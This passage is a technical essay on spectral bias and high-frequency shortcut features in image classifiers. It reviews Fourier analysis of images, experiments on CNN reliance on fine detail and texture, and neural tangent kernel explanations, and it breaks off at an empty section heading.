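# Why vision networks learn high-frequency spurious features, and how architecture and capacity change this

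## Image frequencies, function frequencies and spurious features

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as zebra, container ship or benign mole, from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs labelled examples through the network and uses a method called gradient descent to adjust the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. This favours anything in the pictures that predicts the label, whether or not it will still do so next year or with another camera.

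Some of these predictive features are very fine-grained, such as stripes, film grain, and the faint trace that a particular sensor leaves in every photograph it takes. People often don't notice such patterns, and a little blur can remove them, so a classifier that depends on them may fail unexpectedly. Neural networks also have a well-documented tendency to fit smooth functions before jagged ones, which seems like it should steer them away from fine detail. To work out whether it does, we need a precise way to describe how fine a detail is, and Fourier analysis provides one.

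### Pictures as sums of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. One can also write it as a sum of waves, ripples of light and dark that run across the whole picture, each with its own direction, spacing, strength and starting position. The Fourier transform finds the strength and position of each wave. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe it as a change of basis, much like rotating the axes of a graph: the coordinates change, the object stays the same, and nothing gets lost. For an image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, where $I(p,q)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $p$ and column $q$,

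$$F(u,v)=\sum_{p,\,q} I(p,q)\,\exp\left[-2\pi i\left(\frac{up}{H}+\frac{vq}{W}\right)\right]$$

Here $u$ and $v$ count how many full cycles of light and dark the wave completes down and across the picture. $F(u,v)$ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the wave's strength and whose angle gives its position, or phase. The entry at $u=v=0$ is the overall brightness. A colour image has three such grids, one per colour channel.

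For a square image, the radius $r=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, measured from that zero entry, is a wave's spatial frequency, or image frequency. It measures how quickly brightness or colour varies across the image, regardless of the wave's direction. A wave with $r=2$ is broad shading. In an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size, the finest wave along either axis completes 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. The unit is cycles per image, so the frequency of a zebra's stripes depends on how far away the photographer stood. If the zebra's flank fills a tenth of the image's width instead of all of it, the frequency of its stripes is ten times higher.

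Splitting a picture into its coarse and fine parts is then easy. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the recipe that much of the later work follows:

$$I_{\text{low}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left[K_R\,F\right],\qquad I_{\text{high}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left[(1-K_R)\,F\right]$$

The Fourier transform splits the image into waves, which are sorted into those inside a radius $R$ (where the mask $K_R$ equals 1) and those outside it (where $K_R$ equals 0). The inverse transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ then turns each group back into a picture. The low-pass version $I_{\text{low}}$ looks like an out-of-focus photograph, and the high-pass version $I_{\text{high}}$ looks like a flat grey field with outlines and texture on it. The two add up exactly to the original. The experimenter chooses $R$, so "high-frequency" can mean different bands in different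 experiments.

A filter can also weaken frequencies gradually instead of cutting them off sharply. Fleet and Jepson give the example of a smoothing filter that replaces each pixel in a row with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, using weights ¼, ½ and ¼. If a wave advances by an angle $\omega$ per pixel, the filter multiplies its strength by $(1+\cos\omega)/2$. Constant brightness is unchanged, a wave that repeats every four pixels is reduced to half strength, and one that alternates from pixel to pixel vanishes. By the convolution theorem, sliding any fixed set of weights over an image multiplies each of its frequencies by a fixed factor.

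### Where a photograph keeps its energy

The squared magnitude $|F(u,v)|^2$ is the power of a wave. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, review measurements by many groups and conclude that in photographs of the ordinary world, power averaged over all directions falls with frequency $f$ (the radius $r$) as $1/f^p$, with $p$ typically near 2. One well-known data set behind this result is a series of pictures of trees, rocks and a stream that the physicists Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey state park. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope close to −2 on a separate collection. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the first reports of the law to 1987 and describes it as robust across image sets that mix people, animals, vehicles and buildings, indoors and out.

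The reason the exponent is 2 is less settled. Simoncelli and Olshausen list several candidates. The visual world may look statistically the same at every magnification, and only a power law keeps its shape when the scale changes. The spectrum may instead come from sharp edges, which have a $1/f^2$ spectrum themselves, or from the particular distribution of the sizes and distances of objects. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, combine these ideas. They attribute the power law to a mixture of slow brightness changes within objects and abrupt changes at their boundaries, which recurs at all scales.

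Under this law a wave ten times finer has, on average, a hundredth of the power. In that sense fine detail carries little energy, but there are many more fine waves than coarse ones. The number of waves in a thin ring grows in proportion to $r$, so the energy of the ring falls only as $1/r$, and every doubling of the radius adds about the same total. In a 224-pixel image with an exact inverse-square spectrum, the waves between $r=56$ and $r=112$ make up three quarters of all the waves out to 112. They hold about a seventh of the energy (not counting overall brightness), which is small but not negligible. *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) tests how much of each frequency band can be recovered from inside a network, using bands that widen with frequency so that the finest ones still contain enough signal. It also calls the power spectrum of natural images $1/f$, but that exponent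 fits the amplitude, which is the square root of the power and is often confused with it.

The energy of a frequency component is a poor guide to how much information it carries. Simoncelli and Olshausen show a patch of random noise that has the spectrum of a natural image but contains no edges or contours. They also show a natural image filtered so that all its frequencies have equal power, and its lines and contours are still plainly visible. A weak component can therefore carry a lot of information about what is in a picture, and a network can compensate for the weakness with larger weights.

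### The other kind of frequency

A trained classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a list of class scores. Each 224-by-224 colour image is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel, so changing the image means moving through this space. Function frequency is how quickly the class scores change during that movement.

Researchers cannot compute a Fourier transform in 150,528 dimensions, so they sample it. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) blend one test image into another in small equal steps (typically 50 to 100), record the class probabilities at each step, and compute the one-dimensional Fourier transform of the resulting curve. The function has low frequency along that path if the probabilities change smoothly, and high frequency if they jump back and forth. A companion method adds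 wave-shaped noise to the training labels and checks which waves the network learns. Using both methods, they found that modern classifiers fit low-frequency functions first, a tendency called spectral bias.

Image frequency and function frequency are defined independently. For example, a classifier could use only an image's average brightness, which is the lowest image frequency, and switch its answer each time that average rises by one hundredth. This classifier would compute a function of very high frequency.

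Researchers still confuse image frequency with function frequency. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports "wide misconceptions" about the distinction and begins by defining both terms. It also calls function frequency "responsive frequency", while other papers use "response frequency". Even papers that distinguish the two disagree about the order in which networks learn frequencies. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes them correctly, then states that networks learn from low to high in both senses. He and colleagues accept this only for function frequency, and argue that the dataset decides which image frequencies a network learns first. They add that coarse structure usually dominates real photo collections, so networks may well start with low image frequencies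 in most cases. The confusion has probably lasted partly because the mistaken version often gives the right prediction.

### A zebra, a horse and a person in zebra print

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) used a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large photo collection, in which zebras are the only striped things. The zebra pictures have markedly more energy at middle and high frequencies than the rest. At least two features predict the label "zebra", namely the stripes and the shape of the horse-like body. The stripes are easier to use because almost any piece of flank shows them, whereas recognising the shape requires combining legs, neck and back in every pose. A network that has learned the stripes makes hardly any errors on zebras, so little training signal remains to push it towards the shape. This tendency to use the easiest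 predictive feature and neglect harder ones that are equally or more predictive is called simplicity bias.

A horse has a zebra's body shape but no stripes. A network that had learned the shape would rate it as very zebra-like, while for one that had learned only stripes, the image would lack the feature it relies on. A network that Wang and colleagues trained misclassified a picture of a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra, with high confidence.

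The body is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds both in training and in use. The stripes, taken alone, are a spurious feature, or shortcut, because they predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A feature is spurious only relative to a label and to the places where people will use the classifier. Real zebras do have stripes, so stripes would be a good cue if printed fabric never appeared in the images being classified.

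The definition doesn't involve frequency either. If most of the zebras in the training set stand on dry yellow grass, a broad patch of yellow is a shortcut too, and it is a very low-frequency feature.

### How the data can change

Shortcuts cause errors under distribution shift, when the data a model is later used on differs from its training data. Test images sampled in the same way as the training images are in-distribution, and images sampled differently are out-of-distribution. High accuracy on in-distribution tests can't rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut works on those images too.

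The mildest-looking shifts are corruptions such as sensor noise, blur and heavy compression, which lower a photograph's quality without changing its content. They act directly on the image's frequency spectrum. Blur removes high frequencies. Random pixel noise adds equal power at all frequencies, so it obscures the high frequencies first, because the image itself has the least power there. A classifier that relies on crisp stripes is vulnerable to both.

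Wang and colleagues built a test set that varies the style in which subjects are depicted, with 70 images per class in seven styles, including painting, sketch, sculpture and toys. They also replaced each class with a related one, so horses stand in for zebras. A pencil sketch keeps an animal's outline but usually drops its colour and much of its coat's texture.

When subgroup proportions shift, the individual pictures may look just like those in training, and only the mixture differs. Suppose 95% of the training zebras stand on grass and 5% on the concrete of a zoo, and the classifier gets 99% of the first group right and 40% of the second. Its overall accuracy on zebras is 96%. If half the zebras are in zoos when the classifier is used, its accuracy falls to about 70%, even though it has seen both kinds of picture in training. Researchers who study such cases therefore report worst-group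 accuracy, here 40%, alongside the average. This kind of failure need not involve image frequency, and training on blurred photographs, for example, might reduce a classifier's reliance on stripes but not on grass.

### What the layers do

Convolution and pooling are among the operations that largely determine what happens to fine detail as an image passes through the layers of a vision network. A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights across its input and outputs a weighted sum at each position, so it is a filter in the sense above. A pooling layer replaces each small block of values with their average or maximum, which produces a coarser grid.

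Attention is the characteristic operation of vision transformers. These networks cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector called a token. A 224×224-pixel image gives 256 tokens if the patches are 14 pixels wide, and 49 if they are 32 pixels wide. An attention layer then updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and computes the weights for each image from the tokens' contents.

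The network labels the person in zebra print "zebra", although none of these operations, as described, obviously favours stripes over bodies. Pooling and averaging might even seem to work against fine detail, most of a photograph's energy lies in its coarse structure, and spectral bias favours functions that change slowly. How can a network biased towards smooth functions rely on fine detail?

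## Do trained classifiers rely on high-frequency detail?

Asking why vision networks learn high-frequency spurious features assumes that trained networks rely on fine detail, which researchers have debated since 2017. Their measurements agree more than their conclusions do, because they use different cutoffs between low and high frequencies and define reliance differently.

### Taking the detail away

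Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which consist mainly of convolution layers. CNNs outperformed people on some photo collections but could fail on adversarial examples, which are images whose pixels an attacker has changed so slightly that people hardly notice. Jo and Bengio suspected that the networks owed their high scores to "surface statistical regularities", meaning superficial patterns shared by training and test photographs. An ordinary test set can't reveal this because it contains the same patterns, so they made new test sets that changed the image statistics but kept the objects recognisable to people.

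They used two datasets of 32×32-pixel colour images, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes such as frog, ship and truck). Their low-pass filter kept frequencies up to radius 11 in CIFAR-10 (about 37% of all frequencies) and 4.25 in SVHN (about 6%). A second filter deleted each frequency with a probability of one in ten, using the same random selection for every image. They then trained CNNs with 92 and 200 layers on each version of the data and tested every network on every version.

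On CIFAR-10, a 200-layer network trained on ordinary images misclassified 5.2% of ordinary test images and 23.4% of low-pass ones, which lack detail above radius 11. A network trained on low-pass images misclassified 6.4% and 7.1%, respectively. The first network had come to depend on high-frequency detail that it hardly needed. Removing the detail at test time raised its error by 18 percentage points, although training without it raised the error on ordinary images by only about one point. Depth made little difference, since the 92-layer network's error rose by 20 points when the detail was removed.

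Missing detail may not explain the whole loss. The random filter removes only a tenth of the frequencies, spread over the whole spectrum, yet it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by six points, so these networks seem to perform poorly on unfamiliar image statistics in general. A sharp low-pass cut also leaves faint ripples beside edges, which were absent from the training images. The 28-point gap in the paper's abstract comes from networks trained on randomly filtered images and tested on low-pass ones, so it is a poor measure of the effect of ordinary training. On SVHN, the low-pass filter lowered accuracy by only 6.4 points, although it removed far more of the spectrum, probably because a few broad strokes are enough to distinguish the digits.

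Training on all three versions at once reduced the CIFAR-10 error to between 5.4% and 7.3% on each. Jo and Bengio thought this more likely gave the network a superficial tolerance of these particular filters than taught it anything about objects.

### Eight pictures split at radius 12

*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* tests a ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, separately on the low- and high-frequency parts of CIFAR-10 test images, split at $r=12$. The paper shows eight images that the network labels correctly from the original or from the high-frequency part alone, but wrongly from the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible.

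One explanation is that people label images by their coarse content, but fine detail happens to correlate with that content within a given dataset, so a network may learn to use both. Under this explanation, the effect differs from overfitting because the fine patterns can hold across the training, validation and test images.

Suppose a network gives different answers for an image $x$ and its low-pass version $x_{\text{low}}$, while a person gives both the same label. The network must be wrong about at least one of them. It therefore can't be both accurate on $x$ and robust to every change of size up to $\epsilon$ if $\epsilon$ is at least the distance between $x$ and $x_{\text{low}}$. This explains adversarial examples only if that distance is small, and removing all frequencies above $r=12$ may well change the pixels more than a typical attack does.

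The researchers selected the eight pictures, so we can't infer from them how common the pattern is. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, give figures for the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Their ResNet-18 classified 83% of the images correctly after a low-pass filter at $r=12$, and 24% after the matching high-pass filter. It misclassified only 17% of the low-pass images, so pictures like the eight could make up at most 17% of the test set for that network. The two groups trained their networks differently, but I would be surprised if such pictures were a majority for the first group's network.

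In a further test, the Carnegie Mellon group trained networks on either the coarse or the fine part of each image and tested them on complete images. At $r=12$, the network trained on the coarse part scored 75%. The network trained on the fine part fitted 98% of its training images but scored 10% on the test, no better than guessing. The group concluded that coarse patterns generalise better. But complete images contain broad shading that the second network had never seen, so its failure doesn't show that fine detail lacks information about the label. *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Abello, Hirata and Wang, 2021) cites earlier work by Yin and colleagues in which classifiers trained only on high frequencies did reasonably well.

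The group also tested object detection, in which a network has to locate objects as well as name them, on larger photographs. The detector's average precision was 35.6% on the originals, 27.5% on versions with only the frequencies up to $r=128$, and 10.7% on versions with only the frequencies above it. Although removing the high frequencies lowered average precision, the detector recognised some objects better without them in 1,684 of the roughly 5,000 photographs.

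### Shuffled labels and smoothed kernels

A large network can memorise its training images, yet it still learns general patterns. To find out why, the Carnegie Mellon group trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and another with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising individual images. The first network trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, while the second needed 300 to reach a similar training accuracy. During training, the group tested both networks on low-pass copies of the training images.

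With true labels, the network classified about 40% of the copies at $r=4$ correctly after a single epoch. With shuffled labels, it learned almost nothing that worked on those copies. The group interprets this to mean that a network learns coarse patterns first when they predict the label, adds fine ones later to gain accuracy, and has no preference when neither kind predicts anything. They suspect that this order comes from the data, since people organised and labelled the collection by what they could see. The eight pictures therefore seem less complete as evidence, because the same kind of network started with coarse structure.

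The group's other experiment changed the network instead of the images. A first-layer kernel (a convolution's grid of weights) passes on little high-frequency signal if neighbouring weights are similar. The group therefore took a trained network and added to each first-layer weight a multiple $\rho$ of the sum of its eight neighbours:

$$w_{i,j}\leftarrow w_{i,j}+\rho\sum_{(h,k)\in N(i,j)}w_{h,k}$$

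With $\rho=1$ and no retraining, accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Accuracy under PGD, an attack that builds up a misleading change in many small steps, rose from 0.3% to 8.6% with each pixel change limited to 3% of the brightness range. Both changes are in the direction we would expect if the network had been using fine detail that attackers could exploit.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the lost accuracy probably has nothing to do with frequency. The formula adds weights without rescaling them, so at $\rho=1$ it multiplies a kernel's response to uniform brightness by nine. Later layers then receive values on a scale that did not occur in training. The accuracy of 8.6% is also below the 10% expected from guessing.

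### Which band matters most?

Abello and colleagues objected that cut-offs such as 11 and 12 are the experimenter's choice. They divided the spectrum into rings, which they call discs, each holding an equal share of what they call energy, and deleted one disc at a time. They measured a disc's importance by how much accuracy a network lost without it. They used five discs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten for two collections of 160-pixel images, one of animals from ImageNet and one of faces. On each collection they tested three families of CNN.

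The results depended heavily on the dataset. The third and fourth discs mattered most in CIFAR-10, and the second and third in SVHN. In the animal and face photographs, lower frequencies tended to matter more. The CNN families lost different amounts of accuracy, but from nearly the same discs, and depth had little effect. The researchers found "no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias" and thought "mid-frequency" might be a better name for what they saw.

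They also divided each accuracy loss by the mean squared error that the deletion introduced into the image. This ratio was highest for the middle and high frequencies in every collection, partly because of how they built the discs. They use "energy" to mean a wave's magnitude, not its square. Ten waves of strength 10 and a hundred waves of strength 1 both add up to 100, but their squares add up to 1,000 and 100. The squared error from deleting waves is proportional to the sum of their squares (Parseval's theorem), so deleting a disc of many weak waves distorts the image less. The outer discs consist of many weak waves, so their ratios will be high unless the accuracy loss shrinks as fast as the squared error, even if the network makes little use of them. The ratio is still useful for judging how little an attacker could distort an image and still disrupt a classifier.

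Lin and colleagues seem to disagree, concluding that CNNs use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. The table gives the accuracy of two of their ResNet-50 networks on filtered CIFAR-10 images. One was trained normally and scored 95.4% on unfiltered images. The other was trained on images that combined the fine part of one picture with the coarse part of a picture from another class, labeled with the class of the picture that supplied the fine part.

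| Cut-off $r$ | Normal training, coarse part only | Normal training, fine part only | Swapped training, coarse part only | Swapped training, fine part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% | 82.3% | 10.0% | 78.4% |
| 8 | 32.1% | 41.0% | 10.0% | 76.3% |
| 12 | 81.5% | 15.9% | 9.5% | 64.2% |
| 16 | 90.7% | 11.4% | 40.0% | 11.1% |

The normally trained network seems to depend on high frequencies when the cut-off is 4 and on low frequencies when it is 12. Adding the band between 4 and 12 to the coarse images raises accuracy by 66 points, and removing it from the fine images lowers accuracy by the same amount. The network therefore depends heavily on this middle band, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 result of Abello and colleagues.

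These results are also close to the earliest ones. Removing frequencies above $r=12$ lowered this network's accuracy by 14 points, and removing those above $r=11$ lowered the accuracy of Jo and Bengio's network by 18. The two groups interpreted these losses differently, and both interpretations are fair. Jo and Bengio concluded that their network depended on surface statistics, because people still recognise the filtered objects easily. Lin and colleagues found that removing lower bands reduced accuracy much more, and concluded that the network made little use of the highest ones.

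Lin and colleagues also measured how well a network separates the classes internally. They fed it one frequency band of the images at a time, recorded the values in its second-to-last layer, and plotted their distribution for each class. The less the distributions overlap, the easier the classes are to tell apart. Simple statistics of edge directions, computed directly from the images, separated the classes noticeably in every band. The network's values separated them better at low and middle frequencies, but at the highest frequencies the classes nearly merged. The finest detail therefore carried some information about the label, but the trained network used little of it. The test itself may have caused part of the merging, because the network had never trained on isolated bands.

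These measures test different things, which explains most of the apparent conflict between their results. Deleting a frequency band shows whether the network can classify images without it, but can understate how much the network uses that band if other bands carry the same information. Showing a band alone tests whether it is enough for classification, but the resulting image is very unlike the training images. Accuracy lost per unit of distortion is mainly relevant to attacks. Class separation describes what information remains in the network's internal representations.

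The meaning of "high frequency" also depends on image size. A 32-pixel image contains at most 16 cycles along either axis, so the "high" frequencies of CIFAR-10 would count as coarse structure in a 224-pixel photograph, where the limit is 112. On larger ImageNet pictures of animals, a ResNet-50 that Lin and colleagues trained scored 78.8% with frequencies up to $r=32$, 89.5% up to 64 and 91.7% up to 128, so the finest detail added only about two points. Results from CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence that classifiers of ordinary photographs depend on grain or sensor traces.

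The swapped images show that a CNN can learn to use higher frequencies when training encourages it. Its accuracy on the part above $r=12$ rose from 16% to 64%. In another experiment, stronger high frequencies were useful to the network only when they helped to predict the label. Lin and colleagues strengthened the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, either in the same way for every class or differently for each. On the part above $r=10$, a network trained on the class-specific version scored 79%, compared with 43% for an ordinary network and 20% for one trained on the uniform version.

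### Texture, edges and frequency

Researchers also debate how much classifiers rely on texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and CNNs sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, while 77.9% of a ResNet-50's matched the texture. For three other CNNs, the texture share was between 57% and 83%.

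Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, though many later papers use the word to mean high frequency. By their definition, many bottles side by side form a texture, even though each bottle has a large outline. Shape and low frequency are also different things. They retrained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The retrained network chose shape over texture 81% of the time and was more robust than the original to almost every distortion they tried, but it did worse under low-pass filtering. They suggest this was because the paintings contained unusually strong high frequencies.

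Convolution alone doesn't explain the preference for texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith) found that CNNs trained on images with conflicting shape and texture cues learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They argue that the "texture" in the hybrid pictures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that it took up more area than the shape because it covered the background as well as the object. Participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

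Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the tiles, using nine large tiles for global shape and 36 small ones for local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. They removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

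| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Shuffling 36 tiles leaves the texture inside each tile intact. If the standard network could classify images by surface texture alone, it should have performed much better. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance considerably.

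The tile result is good evidence against a simple texture account, but the researchers acknowledge that shuffling also creates a grid of false edges, which may itself disturb the network. Small windows do contain plenty of information about the label. Geirhos and colleagues tested a CNN that could combine information only within windows of 33 by 33 pixels, and the right ImageNet label was among its top five predictions 86% of the time.

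The smoothing result is less decisive. The standard network lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%, so the network still depended far more than people did on the detail that smoothing removed. Burgert and colleagues also chose most of their pictures from those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures may contain several cues that are each enough to classify them, so removing one would reduce accuracy less than in a typical photograph.

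The main problem for the question of frequency is that the filter left 49% of the high-frequency energy in place, by the researchers' own measurements. Much of that energy is presumably at the edges the filter is designed to keep. A sharp edge contains waves of all frequencies, so a network that relies on local contours can also rely on high frequencies, and Burgert and colleagues' results are compatible with that. Gaussian blur leaves less of the high-frequency energy (31%), but it also damages the contours more.

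Their results for other kinds of image fit the earlier finding that the data matter more than the CNN family. A ResNet-50 trained on images of the ground from above lost much more accuracy when they smoothed the texture, and one trained on medical images was generally more sensitive to the loss of colour. Fields and residential areas look like textures from the air, so relying on texture may be sensible there.

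### Does using fine detail make a classifier worse?

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They used the hybrid pictures to measure each network's preference for shape over texture. They measured spectral bias as the ratio of a network's accuracy on low-pass or high-pass images to its accuracy on the originals, averaged over four cut-offs. They also added noise at different frequencies to find each network's critical band, the range in which noise disrupts recognition most. They then tested whether these measures correlated with accuracy on ordinary test images, corrupted images, artistic depictions such as sketches, and adversarial examples.

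None of these biases explained performance across all four kinds of test. Networks with a stronger shape preference tended to be less accurate on ordinary images. Networks that relied more on low frequencies tended to resist adversarial attacks better, but over the whole set of networks this reliance had no meaningful correlation with performance on the other kinds of test. The centre of the critical band did not correlate with performance on any of them. A stronger shape preference also did not always come with more reliance on low frequencies. The network trained on repainted images chose shape 81% of the time but kept only 56% of its accuracy on low-pass images, while the baseline chose shape 21% of the time and kept 63%.

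Networks that relied more on high frequencies tended to perform better on everything except adversarial examples. The benefit levelled off quickly, and sometimes reversed, once a network could classify a few high-pass images. Even the network that relied on high frequencies most recognised only 9% of images from the high band alone, though random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

These are correlations among networks that differ in many ways, and Gavrikov and Keuper don't claim that fine detail caused the improvement. They worry that some of the improvement may come from frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that suffice to assign an image to a class. But they point out that the correlation appears on many test sets, which are unlikely to all contain the same shortcuts.

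## Why a preference for smooth functions permits high-frequency cues

The CNNs in these experiments used middle and high image frequencies to some extent, even though gradient descent fits slowly varying functions first. This is possible because an output that changes slowly as the image changes can still depend on fine detail. The bias toward slowly varying functions also has some indirect effect on the use of fine detail, and we need to know where the bias comes from to see how large that effect is.

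### Ten sine waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) named the bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* and demonstrated it on a problem simple enough to measure exactly. The input was a single number between 0 and 1, and the target was a sum of ten sine waves that completed 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over that interval. The network had six layers of 256 ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained it to reproduce the target at 200 evenly spaced points. Every 100 training steps, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and compared the strength of each wave with its strength in the target.

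The network reproduced the slowest waves first and the fastest last. In a second version, amplitude increased with frequency, from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Fitting the fastest wave would then have reduced the squared error a hundred times as much as fitting the slowest, but the network still learned the slow waves first.

Rahaman and colleagues also made small random changes to the parameters of a trained network. The fast waves in its output deteriorated much more than the slow ones, which suggests that a network needs finely tuned parameters to produce a rapidly varying function.

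In an experiment on real images, they trained a network to distinguish two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and added a wave-shaped error to the labels. The wave varied across the space of possible images, so a low-frequency wave gave similar images similar errors. Low-frequency waves reduced the network's best performance on held-out images, but high-frequency waves hardly affected it because the network learned the true labels before it began to fit the wave.

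Xu, Zhang and Xiao made the same observation independently in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) and called it the frequency principle. In *Frequency Principle* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues extended the tests to larger networks. For each image, they averaged the labels of all the images, giving more weight to those with similar pixel values. This average is the slowly varying part of the labels, and the remainder is the rapidly varying part. They split the network's outputs in the same way during training. The error in the slow part fell sooner than the error in the rapid part, both in a fully connected network (one without convolutions) trained on MNIST and in two CNNs trained on CIFAR-10.

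The frequency principle also predicts which tasks will be hard for networks. The parity function outputs whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any single entry flips the output, so the function is about as far from smooth as a function can be. Xu and colleagues use the principle to explain why networks generalise badly on parity.

### How gradient descent produces the bias

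A training step that corrects the output for one example also changes the output for others. Let $r$ be the list of current errors, one per training example, and let $H_{ij}$ measure how much correcting example $j$ changes the output for example $i$. In a very wide network $H$ hardly changes during training, so for small steps

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\eta H r$$

where $t$ counts training steps and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The matrix $H$ has certain patterns of error, its eigenvectors, that it only rescales. The scaling factor $\mu_i$ of a pattern is its eigenvalue. If we write the error as a sum of these patterns, each one shrinks at its own rate:

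$$c_i(t)=c_i(0)\,e^{-\eta\mu_i t}$$

Here $c_i$ is the amount of pattern $i$ that remains in the error. The neural tangent kernel is the function that gives $H_{ij}$ for any pair of inputs. Its eigenfunctions extend the same patterns to all possible inputs.

Smooth patterns have large eigenvalues because correcting the error on one example mostly affects similar examples. These corrections reinforce each other when the error is smooth, since neighbouring examples need the same correction, but largely cancel when the error alternates rapidly and neighbouring examples need opposite corrections.

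Suppose $\eta=0.1$, a smooth pattern has eigenvalue 1, and a jagged one has eigenvalue 0.01. After 30 steps, the smooth error has fallen to $e^{-3}$, or 5% of its initial size, while 97% of the jagged error remains. The jagged error takes 3,000 steps to fall to 5%. If the jagged error starts ten times larger, it decays at the same rate and needs only about 2,300 more steps to reach a given size. This fits Rahaman and colleagues' result with rising amplitudes.

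Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for inputs spread evenly around a circle. For a wave with $k$ cycles, the eigenvalue falls as $1/k^2$, so training time should grow as $k^2$. They timed four networks, the deepest with ten hidden layers, and the times grew as $k$ to a power between 1.94 and 2.15. In their opening example, a network trained on the sum of two waves learned the slower one, with 4 cycles, in 50 epochs, but took about 22,000 epochs to fit the whole target, whose faster wave had 14 cycles. That is a ratio of about 440, while the $k^2$ law gives about 12, so this single case is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

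### Where the approximation holds

The exponential formula assumes squared error, small steps and a network so wide that its parameters barely move during training, which is known as lazy training. The theorem that Basri and colleagues build on requires the number of hidden units to grow at least as the seventh power of the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is more than $10^{32}$ units. This width is enough for the proof but may not be necessary, and the timing experiments show that much smaller networks can follow the prediction. Basri and colleagues still consider it an open question whether lazy training is relevant to large practical systems.

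Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, relaxed the width requirement for two-layer networks, proving that even fairly narrow ones learn the components with large eigenvalues at rates those eigenvalues determine. Their theorem allows any distribution of inputs, but the eigenfunctions depend on that distribution and are familiar waves, ordered by frequency, only in special cases such as inputs spread evenly over a sphere. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that later proofs of spectral bias also cover uneven inputs. This matters for photographs, which occupy a tiny and very uneven part of the space of possible images.

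Spectral bias also depends on the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) replaced the ReLU with a "hat" function that rises and then falls back to zero. Their theory for a simplified one-dimensional network predicted that this would make the eigenvalues similar in size and remove the bias. The bias did disappear in their experiments with shallow networks, but it remained in networks with ReLU or the S-shaped tanh function. Gradient descent therefore does not always produce spectral bias, although ReLU and its smoothed variants are standard in image classifiers.

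### Stripes and brightness

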